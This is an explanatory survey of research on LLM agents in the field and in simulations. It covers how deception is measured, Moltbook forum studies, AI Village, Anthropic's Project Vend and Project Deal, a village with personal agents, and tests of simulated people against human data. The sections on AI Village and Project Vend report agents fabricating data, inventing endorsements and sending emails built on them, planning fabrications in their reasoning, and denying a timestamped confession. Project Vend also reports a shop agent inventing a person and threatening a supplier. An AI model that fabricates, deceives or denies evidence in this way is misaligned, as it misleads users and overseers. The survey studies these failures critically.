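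Private reasoning can be evidence of intent. If Oskar's program records the thought "I have 12 coins but I'll say the till is empty", the second condition is easy to establish. But an agent can deceive without writing down a plan, and it may write differently if it knows that someone is recording. Casey and colleagues asked agents for private thoughts but, for these reasons, did not use them in the classification. Ahn and colleagues used private notes in which impostors stated the purpose of their actions, because an impostor walking towards a crewmate could be either stalking them or on an innocent errand.

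Most large studies rely on a judging model and compare a sample of its decisions with people's.

| Study | Judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85% agreement with the majority of three people, 120 conversations |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Cohen's kappa of 0.73, 155 exchanges |
| Casey and colleagues | Panel of three models | 85% average agreement on the exact category, 24 runs |

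Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. People are an imperfect standard too, since Su and colleagues' annotators agreed on labels only 73% of the time. Judges may also favour their own outputs. Su and colleagues tested GPT-4o and also used it as the judge and the simulated human. Casey and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing judges from model families they weren't testing.

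KnownLieBench helps distinguish lying from not knowing by first questioning the model about the customer's entitlement. The agent might still invent a fee or a deadline that the first question didn't cover, so the researchers also ran the same cases without the business incentive. Simple mistakes should be about as common in both conditions. Any increase in false claims with the incentive is therefore a better estimate of deception than the total number of false claims.

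## Observations of agents on real platforms

Anyone who studies agents outside the laboratory has to work with events that happened once. KnownLieBench could run the same customer's case twice, with and without a reason to lie, but an observer cannot go back and change the conditions under which an agent emailed a charity or sold its owner's bicycle.

Agents on real platforms are worth studying because they can run for months, whereas Emergence World ran for 15 days. Their mistakes cost real money or waste real people's time. They also meet agents whose owners chose different models and wrote different prompts. But owners usually keep those prompts private and can rewrite them at any time, so a sudden change in an agent's behaviour might only mean that its owner edited the prompt. On an open platform, it can even be unclear whether a model wrote a given post.

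### How an agent comes to post on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit: agents post in communities devoted to particular topics, comment on one another's posts, vote, and earn a popularity score called karma. People are only supposed to watch.

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and carries out tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent reaches the forum. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, which tells the agent to add an item to its heartbeat, the list of chores it works through every 30 minutes. The new item tells the agent to fetch Moltbook's latest checklist and follow it. On each visit, the agent looks at the feed and may comment or write a post before moving on to its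 other chores.

OpenClaw also keeps an identity file, SOUL.md, and a set of memory files, all of which the agent can edit. A post can therefore reflect the agent's description of itself, its notes about the past, Moltbook's checklist, or whatever it has just read in the feed. A sentence that an agent adds about itself to SOUL.md after one visit can influence every later visit. The owner can also edit the file, and outsiders can't see the changes that either of them makes.

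Researchers disagree about whether agents on Moltbook have memory between sessions. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have none that lasts from one session to the next. The model starts each session afresh, but files on the owner's computer remain. Whether an agent takes notes on its visits to Moltbook and reads them next time depends on how its owner set it up. If an agent ignores an earlier conversation, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the conversation was in the prompt but had no effect, or was never in the prompt.

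An agent's public profile is the only self-description that outsiders can read, and it predicts very little about what the agent writes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each post was to its author's profile. They set a threshold that only 5% of randomly matched posts and profiles would exceed, and 5.8% of posts paired with their own author's profile exceeded it. For comments, the figure was 11%. This is poor evidence of character drift, because a one-line profile may have little in common with the SOUL.md that the model reads.

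### Who wrote the posts

Li and colleagues report about 2.6 million registered agents on Moltbook, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had ever posted. Registering takes a single request to Moltbook's server, and a person then confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. These steps don't ensure that a language model writes what the account later publishes. An owner can dictate a post to an agent, and anyone with the account's secret key can post without an agent. Some agents published such keys on the forum.

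Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which used the timing of posts to look for human influence. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who intervenes disrupts that pattern. The study concluded that people had started many of Moltbook's viral episodes.

Irregular timing isn't always a sign of a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study, and 99 of them had irregular timing. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. No person types that fast, and a language model could hardly have written the messages one after another at that speed, so an ordinary script probably sent them.

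Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents were each linked to only one agent. But 71% of those accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography. One person could have opened many blank accounts, so the number of owners is uncertain.

### Do agents respond to rewards?

The three studies reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

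| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | What the researchers tested | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1,044,201 | Posting before and after an agent's most popular post; shared patterns within communities | Agents respond to rewards and converge on norms |
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | Whether later posts move towards popular posts or posts the agent commented on | Agents hardly influence one another |
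| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | Replies, votes, topics and the effects of new instructions | The forum looks social but doesn't function socially |

The basic counts agree. Feng and colleagues found that 2.9% of agents' commenting relationships were mutual, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%. In the latter study, 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 86% of discussions no comment received a reply. (The second figure may be too high, because the researchers' software missed some nested replies.)

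The studies disagree about rewards because they used different tests. Feng and colleagues identified each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. This share averaged about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the reward encouraged the agent to post more.

But the share also depends on how many posts an agent wrote. If an agent has $n$ posts and the most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share that comes afterwards is

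$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

Chance alone would produce a figure of 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten, or about 35% for agents with three or four posts. Chance can't explain a figure of 60%, but the forum's history might. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32% after 5 February. If upvotes became scarcer in the same way, many agents would have had their greatest success early and written most of their posts later.

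Feng and colleagues found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their profiles after their most popular post than before it. But similarity to the profile fell over time anyway, even within an agent's first week. To isolate the effect of the post's popularity, the researchers would need to measure the same change around an ordinary post.

Li and colleagues split each agent's posts into groups of ten and tested whether the next ten moved closer in meaning to the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. On average they didn't move in either direction, and the results looked the same after the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote next.

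More than half of all posts on Moltbook receive no upvotes, so in many groups of ten the "highest-scoring" posts may barely differ from the rest, which would hide a small effect. Despite this weakness, the test is the stronger of the two. The findings are also compatible, since an agent could post more after a success without posting more of the kind of content that succeeded.

Li and colleagues looked for shared reference points by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

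### Shared habits and the token flood

Feng and colleagues grouped the posts in 189 communities by similarity and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 communities, at least one group did. They call these patterns norms and say that agents converge on them. Li and colleagues found that posts grew more alike during the first three days, after which their variety stayed about the same.

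These results would be consistent with each other if the patterns come mainly from shared models and instructions, which would give agents similar habits from the start. A community's topic had little effect on what agents discussed there. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the 863 communities they tested covered nearly every subject, and that the chess community discussed many other subjects but not chess.

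The best test of norms came on 9 February, when accounts published 356,389 posts containing a line of code that was supposed to create units of a token called mbc-20. These posts made up 96% of all posts that day. Li and colleagues' data end the day before, so they differ greatly from the data in *MoltNet*, where such posts make up 57% of the total.

In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 of them complaints. One agent protested that its feed was "90% JSON blobs". Feng and colleagues describe this as agents enforcing norms, but a model that receives a feed full of code might complain on its first visit, before it could have learned any local norms. They also don't show that the complaints changed what anyone posted.

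On 14 February, Moltbook's operators told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. The daily number of such posts there fell by 83%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the rule. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If both figures cover the same days, other posts must have fallen by almost 80%, so the rule explains little of the decline. The share later fell to 15%, then rose to 53% in the week after 25 February, when the operators loosened the rules on following other agents.

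Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Hostility may spread from posts to comments, or some subjects may provoke it in both, and only an experiment like Vaid's could separate these explanations.

### Changing thousands of prompts at once

OpenClaw agents fetch the same checklist, so Moltbook's operators can change part of thousands of prompts by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the instructions and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each.

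On 8 February, the operators limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. But the token flood began the next day and may have brought in many accounts that posted code and never commented. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts, above the stated limit.

Around 1 March, the operators rewrote the checklist to tell agents to reply to activity on their own posts first, to upvote anything they enjoyed, and not to post just because some time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48%. The share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of discussions in which the author took part fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%.

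These results only partly support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. The advice not to post out of habit had the largest apparent effect, while the explicit first priority had no apparent effect in the four days before the data end.

### AI Village and the charity that said no

The organisers of AI Village know every prompt and keep every log, so they can often trace a false belief to its source. AI Digest, which runs the Village, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own computer and access to the internet and a group chat, where the organisers set a new goal every few weeks. By the end of 2025, 19 models had worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village later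 grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how an agent's memory works. After about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add notes to its memory, and a new session begins with those notes in the prompt. If the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The agent thus decides which parts of its past to keep, and in later sessions it usually accepts the notes without checking them.

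One of the agents, OpenAI's o3, often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data and later treated it as real. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the most time-consuming case, in which o3 announced that it had a list of 93 contacts for an event. The list didn't exist, but the other agents agreed that it did, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it.

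In another case, which Kozobarich presents as extreme, the agents' memory made a false claim worse. While working to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal that was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the site was useful, and their notes then listed this as an essential part of future emails. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

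During that goal and another on game development, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. The organisers have since told agents not to send unsolicited messages.

Tekofsky and her colleagues also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. In 64 cases, an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so. Many of the other false claims made by agents in the Village may not have been deception in the sense used earlier, because an agent's prompt no longer contained the truth by the time the agent repeated them.

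Memory also affected how consistently agents behaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, recorded the failures as faults in its computer, and came to expect more of them. For two weeks it was convinced it was trapped, and it published a plea for help. Tekofsky points out that the Village has only one copy of each model, so nobody knows whether another copy with an empty memory would have reached the same conclusion. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept working through setbacks without signs of distress.

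The agents were bad at settling disputes about the past, even when they had good records. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was one, then denied it. Another agent showed the message with its timestamp. Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat, and the agent that first noticed the confession eventually apologised for spreading unverified information.

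In May 2026, the organisers asked the agents to spend a day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that it had twice sent duplicate feedback despite having a rule against this in its memory, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a program that made it fill in a short form before sending any message. (A language model wrote the summary of that day, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.)

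### A shopkeeper that thought it wore a blazer

In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like balances and expected cash flow.

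Claudius lost money. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its later prompts may not have included the announcement, or the model's tendency to please customers may have outweighed it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too generous.

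On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, the company that helped to run the shop, but no such person worked there. When a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another supplier, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

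Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. The meeting never took place, but after telling employees about it, Claudius went back to running the shop as an AI. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how it ended. The invented meeting may have helped end it by giving the model a story that explained both its earlier claims and a return to normal.

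In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had software for tracking customers and stock, and it reported to a second agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Weeks with losses became rare. The researchers changed the model, tools and prompts during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They consider one of the most useful changes to be a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before replying to a request.

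Anthropic gives less credit to Seymour, the chief executive agent. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents shared the same underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots.

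The two also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Copies of Claude use similar spiritual language when they have nothing to do, but these copies had different characters, a shop to run and sales targets. Jobs and character prompts therefore don't always prevent this, though firmer prompts eventually stopped it here.

### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents bought and sold employees' possessions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should behave, and the answers became the agent's prompt. The agents could not consult their owners after that, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

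Unlike most real-world deployments, this one included an experiment. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one determined who exchanged what. Agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each participant had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

Participants made about two more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times.

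Participants gave nearly identical fairness ratings to deals made by the two models. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not notice their disadvantage. That could be true, but 28 rankings are too few to tell, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

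The owners' instructions strongly affected their agents' style but had little effect on results. An employee called Rowan asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy, and it tipped its hat and wiped away tears throughout the bargaining. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The evidence about the model is stronger because Anthropic assigned models at random, while participants chose their own tactics.

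Agents also invented facts here. An employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another agent explained its slow reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet instead of an AI representing one. The error did no harm, since the two people and the dog did spend the day together, but a false detail about a bicycle's brakes could have been more serious.

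### A village where residents had agents

Personal agents interacted on a larger scale at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California, that ran from 30 May to 27 June 2026. Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced that every attendee would have access to an agent and that the agents could talk in a shared online plaza. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents processed 17.5 billion tokens over the four weeks.

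Most residents used Hermes, an open-source agent that keeps a memory and can run scheduled tasks. They talked to it through the messaging app Telegram. Edge City, which organised the event, gave each Hermes agent its own software environment and connected it to the community's calendar, its directory and a service for finding people with shared interests. Residents could also connect an agent they already had, so the agents' models and memories varied.

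Residents sent their agents 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 each over four weeks. That works out at 3.6 million tokens per message. Some requests must have involved many steps, but the agents probably also did much of their work on a schedule.

Much of that work was matchmaking. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the agents found 9,688 potential connections and suggested 572 introductions, of which both people accepted 147. One resident walked up to another and explained that his Hermes agent had told him to come and talk. Acceptance meant only that the two people started a conversation, so fewer may have met in person.

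The agents also published 469 posts on a public forum and drafted a charter for themselves. On 18 June, one called PoolParty proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions as content. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a product, and the argument went on for several rounds. Their objections may have come from their models, their owners' prompts or the charter, and it is impossible to tell which from the posts alone. Some residents also found invented facts in the personal introductions their agents wrote for them.

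A discussion on 13 June shows how hard it can be to count participants. Two replies to an agent's plan for working together appeared under different names, first FollowtheFlowers and then Agent Plaza 03, but the forum's records showed that both came from the same account. One agent may have used two names, two agents may have shared a login, or a person may have written one of the replies. A researcher who counted names would have recorded an exchange between two agents, and might have taken any agreement between them as a sign of social influence.

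## Comparisons with records of real people

An economist who wants simulated townspeople to stand in for real ones needs to know what real people do in the same situation. Suppose she models Oskar on a real baker. She could ask both of them the same survey questions, or follow both for three months and compare how often they repay loans on time. She could also ignore the individuals and compare the share of debts that go unpaid in the simulated town and the real one. Researchers have made comparisons at all three levels, and agents that do well at one often do badly at another. (Smallville's believability ratings belong to none of them, because its residents had no real counterparts.)

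### Agents built from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built agents to imitate 1,052 American adults. Joon Sung Park also led the Smallville project. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions about subjects such as childhood, work, health and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

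The agents are much simpler than Smallville's residents, with no memory store, retrieval or reflection. The program puts the whole interview into the prompt, adds at most four survey questions, and tells the model to answer as that person would. Other versions replace the interview with a short demographic description, a paragraph the participant wrote, or the participant's other survey answers. A combined version includes the interview and the survey answers. To prevent the model from copying, the researchers removed the answers it had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions, which left 150 for scoring.

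### What a normalised accuracy means

People don't always give the same answer twice. In the two surveys, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers on average, so it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to match 100% of them. Normalised accuracy takes this into account:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's first answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

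Suppose the real baker repeats 120 of his 150 answers (80%) and Oskar matches 105 of the originals (70%). Oskar's normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, even though 45 of his 150 answers differ from the baker's original answers.

| What the prompt contains | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Participant's own paragraph | 59.7% | 0.76 |
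| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

A method can score well without using any information about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The combined agents, at 0.92, close about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency. The interview agents close half of it, and the demographic agents only 5%.

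The score can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman with settled opinions ticks the wrong box on one yes-or-no question in ten each time she takes the survey. Her two sets of answers would agree about 82% of the time. An agent that knew her real opinions would match 90% of her first answers, so its score would be 90% divided by 82%, or about 1.10.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites scores of about 85% for interview agents and 70% for demographic agents, from an earlier version of the study. In the current version, GPT-4o scores 0.83 and 0.71. *Identity from the Outside* also notes that the study tests recorded answers, not how an agent behaves over time.

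Much of the interview's value comes from facts that let the model infer answers the participant never stated. One participant mentioned having been on disability for 17 years, so the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work. Claude judged that an average interview stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and implied the answers to another 31%. Agents that received only a random fifth of the interview still matched 67.1% of answers, so a researcher with a small budget might reasonably choose shorter interviews.

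### Good answers, poor predictions of choices

In the economic games, participants made choices such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each agent's choice was from the person's. The average error was 0.27 with the demographic prompt and 0.29 with the combined prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

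Two hours of conversation therefore improved predictions of what people said about politics and religion but not of what they did with money. The interviews contained little information relevant to the games, since Claude found a basis for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Whatever the prompt contained, the agents also chose the option that earned them the most money more often than people did. Mannekote and colleagues found a similar gap between statements and play in the trust game, but in their study the same model produced both. Here the researchers could compare the agents with the people themselves.

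If Oskar answered a survey about honesty exactly as the real baker did, this would be weak evidence about whether Oskar would repay Ruth, so a researcher who cares about repayment should test it directly.

### Three months on a video app

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested predictions of behaviour against logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that also has live streams and a shop. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains 2.12 million actions by 200 users over three months. They grouped users by behaviour and chose one from each group, so the 200 are probably more varied than a random sample.

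For each prediction, the model receives a user profile, the user's past actions and the current situation, such as a description of a video. It predicts whether the user will like or share the video, how long they will watch, or what they will write to customer service. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three people who attempted a sample of the same tasks averaged 56.1. They did not know the users and had to search through long histories, so a better method could score higher than they did.

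The gap between the models and the human annotators depended on the type of action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted viewing time almost as well as the annotators (66.0 against 68.8). On yes-or-no actions such as liking a video, the best model scored 33.1 and the annotators 50.2. A model can estimate viewing time fairly well from the video alone, but a like probably depends more on the particular viewer.

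To separate the contribution of memory from that of the model, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B the user's own history, someone else's, or none. They measured how often it rated an action that happened as more likely than one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with someone else's. Nearly all of the model's ability to predict an individual therefore came from that person's records.

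However, adding more records did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues increased the prompt from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens for 66 users with very long histories, results did not improve consistently. Summaries and retrieval by similarity brought only modest gains. They also traced 180 purchases and similar events back through the logs. More than 60% depended on something over three days old, and 82% involved more than one part of the app. In one case, a user searched for the brand Xiaomi and bought a product 12 days later, after a series of videos and a live stream. Similarity search can miss links like these, as it did with the espresso chain in Garg and colleagues' memory tests.

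### Office routines and a simulated 60 days

A simulation can match people's overall habits closely and still produce unrealistic days. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated office workers with 43 hours of video from a real office. The simulation matched the overall mix and order of activities most closely when it included statistics on what people do at each time of day and what they usually do next. But the same method made each person's behaviour too uniform and broke routines into too many short pieces, so a simulated worker might spend the right number of hours at a desk but get up far too often.

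Long simulations of invented people have no real-life record to match. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated ten characters for 60 days and measured whether their lives stayed coherent and kept developing. They distinguish this from resemblance to real people. Each character has fixed traits and a changing set of goals, plans and known facts. Characters learn about an event only when news of it reaches them. For example, if a laboratory experiment fails, a colleague carries on as before until somebody tells them.

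Repetition is a serious problem over 60 days. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.6 Luna to write each day's actions, 61% to 74% of the actions nearly duplicated others, depending on the prompt, compared with 22% for E2Sim. But E2Sim scored slightly lower than three of the four simpler methods on the main measure of whether changes in a character followed from its experience. The researchers ran each method only once, and the model that wrote the lives also judged them.

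A follow-up test shows why consistency is a poor measure of realism. Gong and colleagues restarted the simulation from day 60 and prevented characters from forming new long-term goals. In the second week, characters had no active project in 30% of time slots, compared with 1% in the full system. Mei, for example, kept taking breaks. Yet the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5, presumably because characters with nothing to do have few chances to act inconsistently.

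### Success comes too easily

The model also tended to write stories in which things went well, even when prompted to consider setbacks. Projects that should have needed several rounds of revision finished too quickly. Gong and colleagues reduced this bias by having the model write several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and having the program pick one at random. A separate step then checked whether the action was possible. When they removed the random choice, the share of actions that did not turn out as stated fell from 49% to 19%. The study had no data from real people to compare with, so it is unknown which figure is closer to real life.

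In the Kuaishou logs, real users liked, shared or bought in fewer than 10% of cases. Chen and colleagues report that simulators overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones, who often wrote angrily to customer service. A shop that tested its complaints procedure on simulated customers would get too little practice handling angry complaints.

These customers' politeness seems hard to reconcile with the interview agents' excessive focus on earning money in the economic games. Training may have taught the models both to reply courteously in conversation and to treat a game with stated payoffs as a problem with a correct answer. Either habit could make a simulated town misleading, and a researcher who corrected only for politeness might still have residents who bargain too shrewdly.

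### Too little variety between people

Some of the missing variety is visible in survey answers. Park and colleagues measured it across their whole sample:

| Measure | Real people | Agents with a demographic prompt | Agents with interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to a question (standard deviation, with people set to 1) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
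| Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The third row means that the agents' opinions are too predictable from their politics. A real conservative may hold several liberal opinions, but an agent built from a one-line description tends to be conservative about everything. The richer prompt reduced all three distortions by more than half but removed none of them. Results also vary by model. GPT-4o with a demographic prompt showed little of the narrowing in the first row.

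The same problem appears in behaviour. Chen and colleagues calculated how often each Kuaishou user took each of 19 actions, then divided how much a user varied over time by how much users differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, so people resembled themselves much more than they resembled others. For simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87. With a ratio near 1, a researcher would struggle to tell whether two weeks of records came from one simulated user or two.

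Too little variety among a simulated town's residents could change what happens there as well as who does it. A few unusual people may start a protest or refuse to join one, and a population of average residents would have no such people. Emergence World's designers avoided uniformity by giving residents sharply different roles, but the invented differences may not match those in a real population.

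### Memory that is too good

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 people with nine models on ten memory tests. In one test, participants see a list of digits and repeat it. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 perfectly. Telling the models to imitate a person in a psychology experiment didn't change this result. Reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few models.

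Scores came much closer to human ones, especially on short-term memory tests, when the researchers let a model read the material and write up to four short notes, then made it answer from the notes alone. But the models' mistakes still differed from people's. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models with four notes and 56% for models with only the reminder. Models with notes often dropped the end of a list, while those with only the reminder usually kept its length and changed a digit or two in the middle.

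Agents in simulated towns combine this excellent recall with sudden gaps. For example, Oskar, the simulated baker, retrieves either the exact terms of Tuesday's loan or, if retrieval fails, nothing about it. A real baker would be more likely to remember owing Ruth "about twenty" and feel uneasy when she walked in. Adding random retrieval failures would lower Oskar's memory score to a human level, but he still wouldn't forget the way people do.

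### Groups of agents and real events

Group outcomes also depend on how people affect one another, which the survey and Kuaishou tests leave out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested *OASIS*, a social media simulator that can run up to a million agents, by recreating the spread of 198 real Twitter posts, each involving 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents the real users' profiles, earlier posts, connections and hours of activity, and used Llama 3 8B, a small model, to decide what each agent did.

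The researchers compared how many users spread each post, how many spread it at the same step, and how long the longest chain of sharing became. The typical error was about 30%. The first two measures were about right on average, but only because errors on different posts cancelled out. The chains were consistently too short, and Yang and colleagues suspect that their simplified recommendation system and incomplete user profiles were the cause. Posts spread much less when the researchers removed the recommendation system, which shows that the rules of the simulated world also affect the results.

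OASIS also repeated a 2013 experiment on herding, in which researchers gave online comments an initial upvote or downvote. After an initial upvote, agents and people gave comments similar scores. After an initial downvote, people tended to correct it with upvotes, while agents were more likely to add further downvotes or withhold likes, a difference that a test using only upvotes would have missed.

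In one test of polarisation, agents discussed whether a writer should take a risk on a great novel, and their advice became more cautious over time. But the prompts had given them cautious views to begin with, and another language model judged the change. The test also had no human comparison, so it doesn't meet the Realism criterion of the PIMMUR audit, and it is unknown whether people would have done the same.

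AgentSociety simulates more than 10,000 agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). Its case studies cover polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes. The last two are easier to compare with real data, because several places have run trials of a basic income and phone data can show how people move before and after a storm. A fall in simulated travel during a hurricane would be weak evidence that the agents are realistic, since almost any language model would keep its character at home if the prompt mentioned a hurricane. It would be more demanding to test how far travel fell, in which districts, and how quickly it recovered.

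Opinion surveys provide such detail for groups that don't interact. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulator got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and about 50% for guessing. On questions held out from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of a group's simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Simply assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole gives an error of only 5.6%. On entirely new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the specialised simulator.

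### From individuals to groups and back

A simulation's accuracy about individuals can differ from its accuracy about the region. Suppose 30 of a region's 100 bakers sell bread on credit, and each baker is represented by one agent. If all 100 agents refuse credit, 70 will match their bakers, but the simulated region will have no credit. If 30 agents chosen at random offer it, the regional figure will be right, but only about 58 agents will match their bakers on average. Having every agent give its most likely answer could therefore improve individual accuracy but make the regional figure worse.

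Individual accuracy carries over to averages when errors in opposite directions cancel out. But it doesn't ensure the right amount of disagreement, as the narrow spread of the interview agents shows. Individual accuracy is even weaker evidence about events in which people respond to one another. If each agent is slightly too willing to follow a downvote, the error can grow with every vote. A correct group total is also little evidence that the individual agents are accurate, since many different sets of bakers could extend the same amount of credit.

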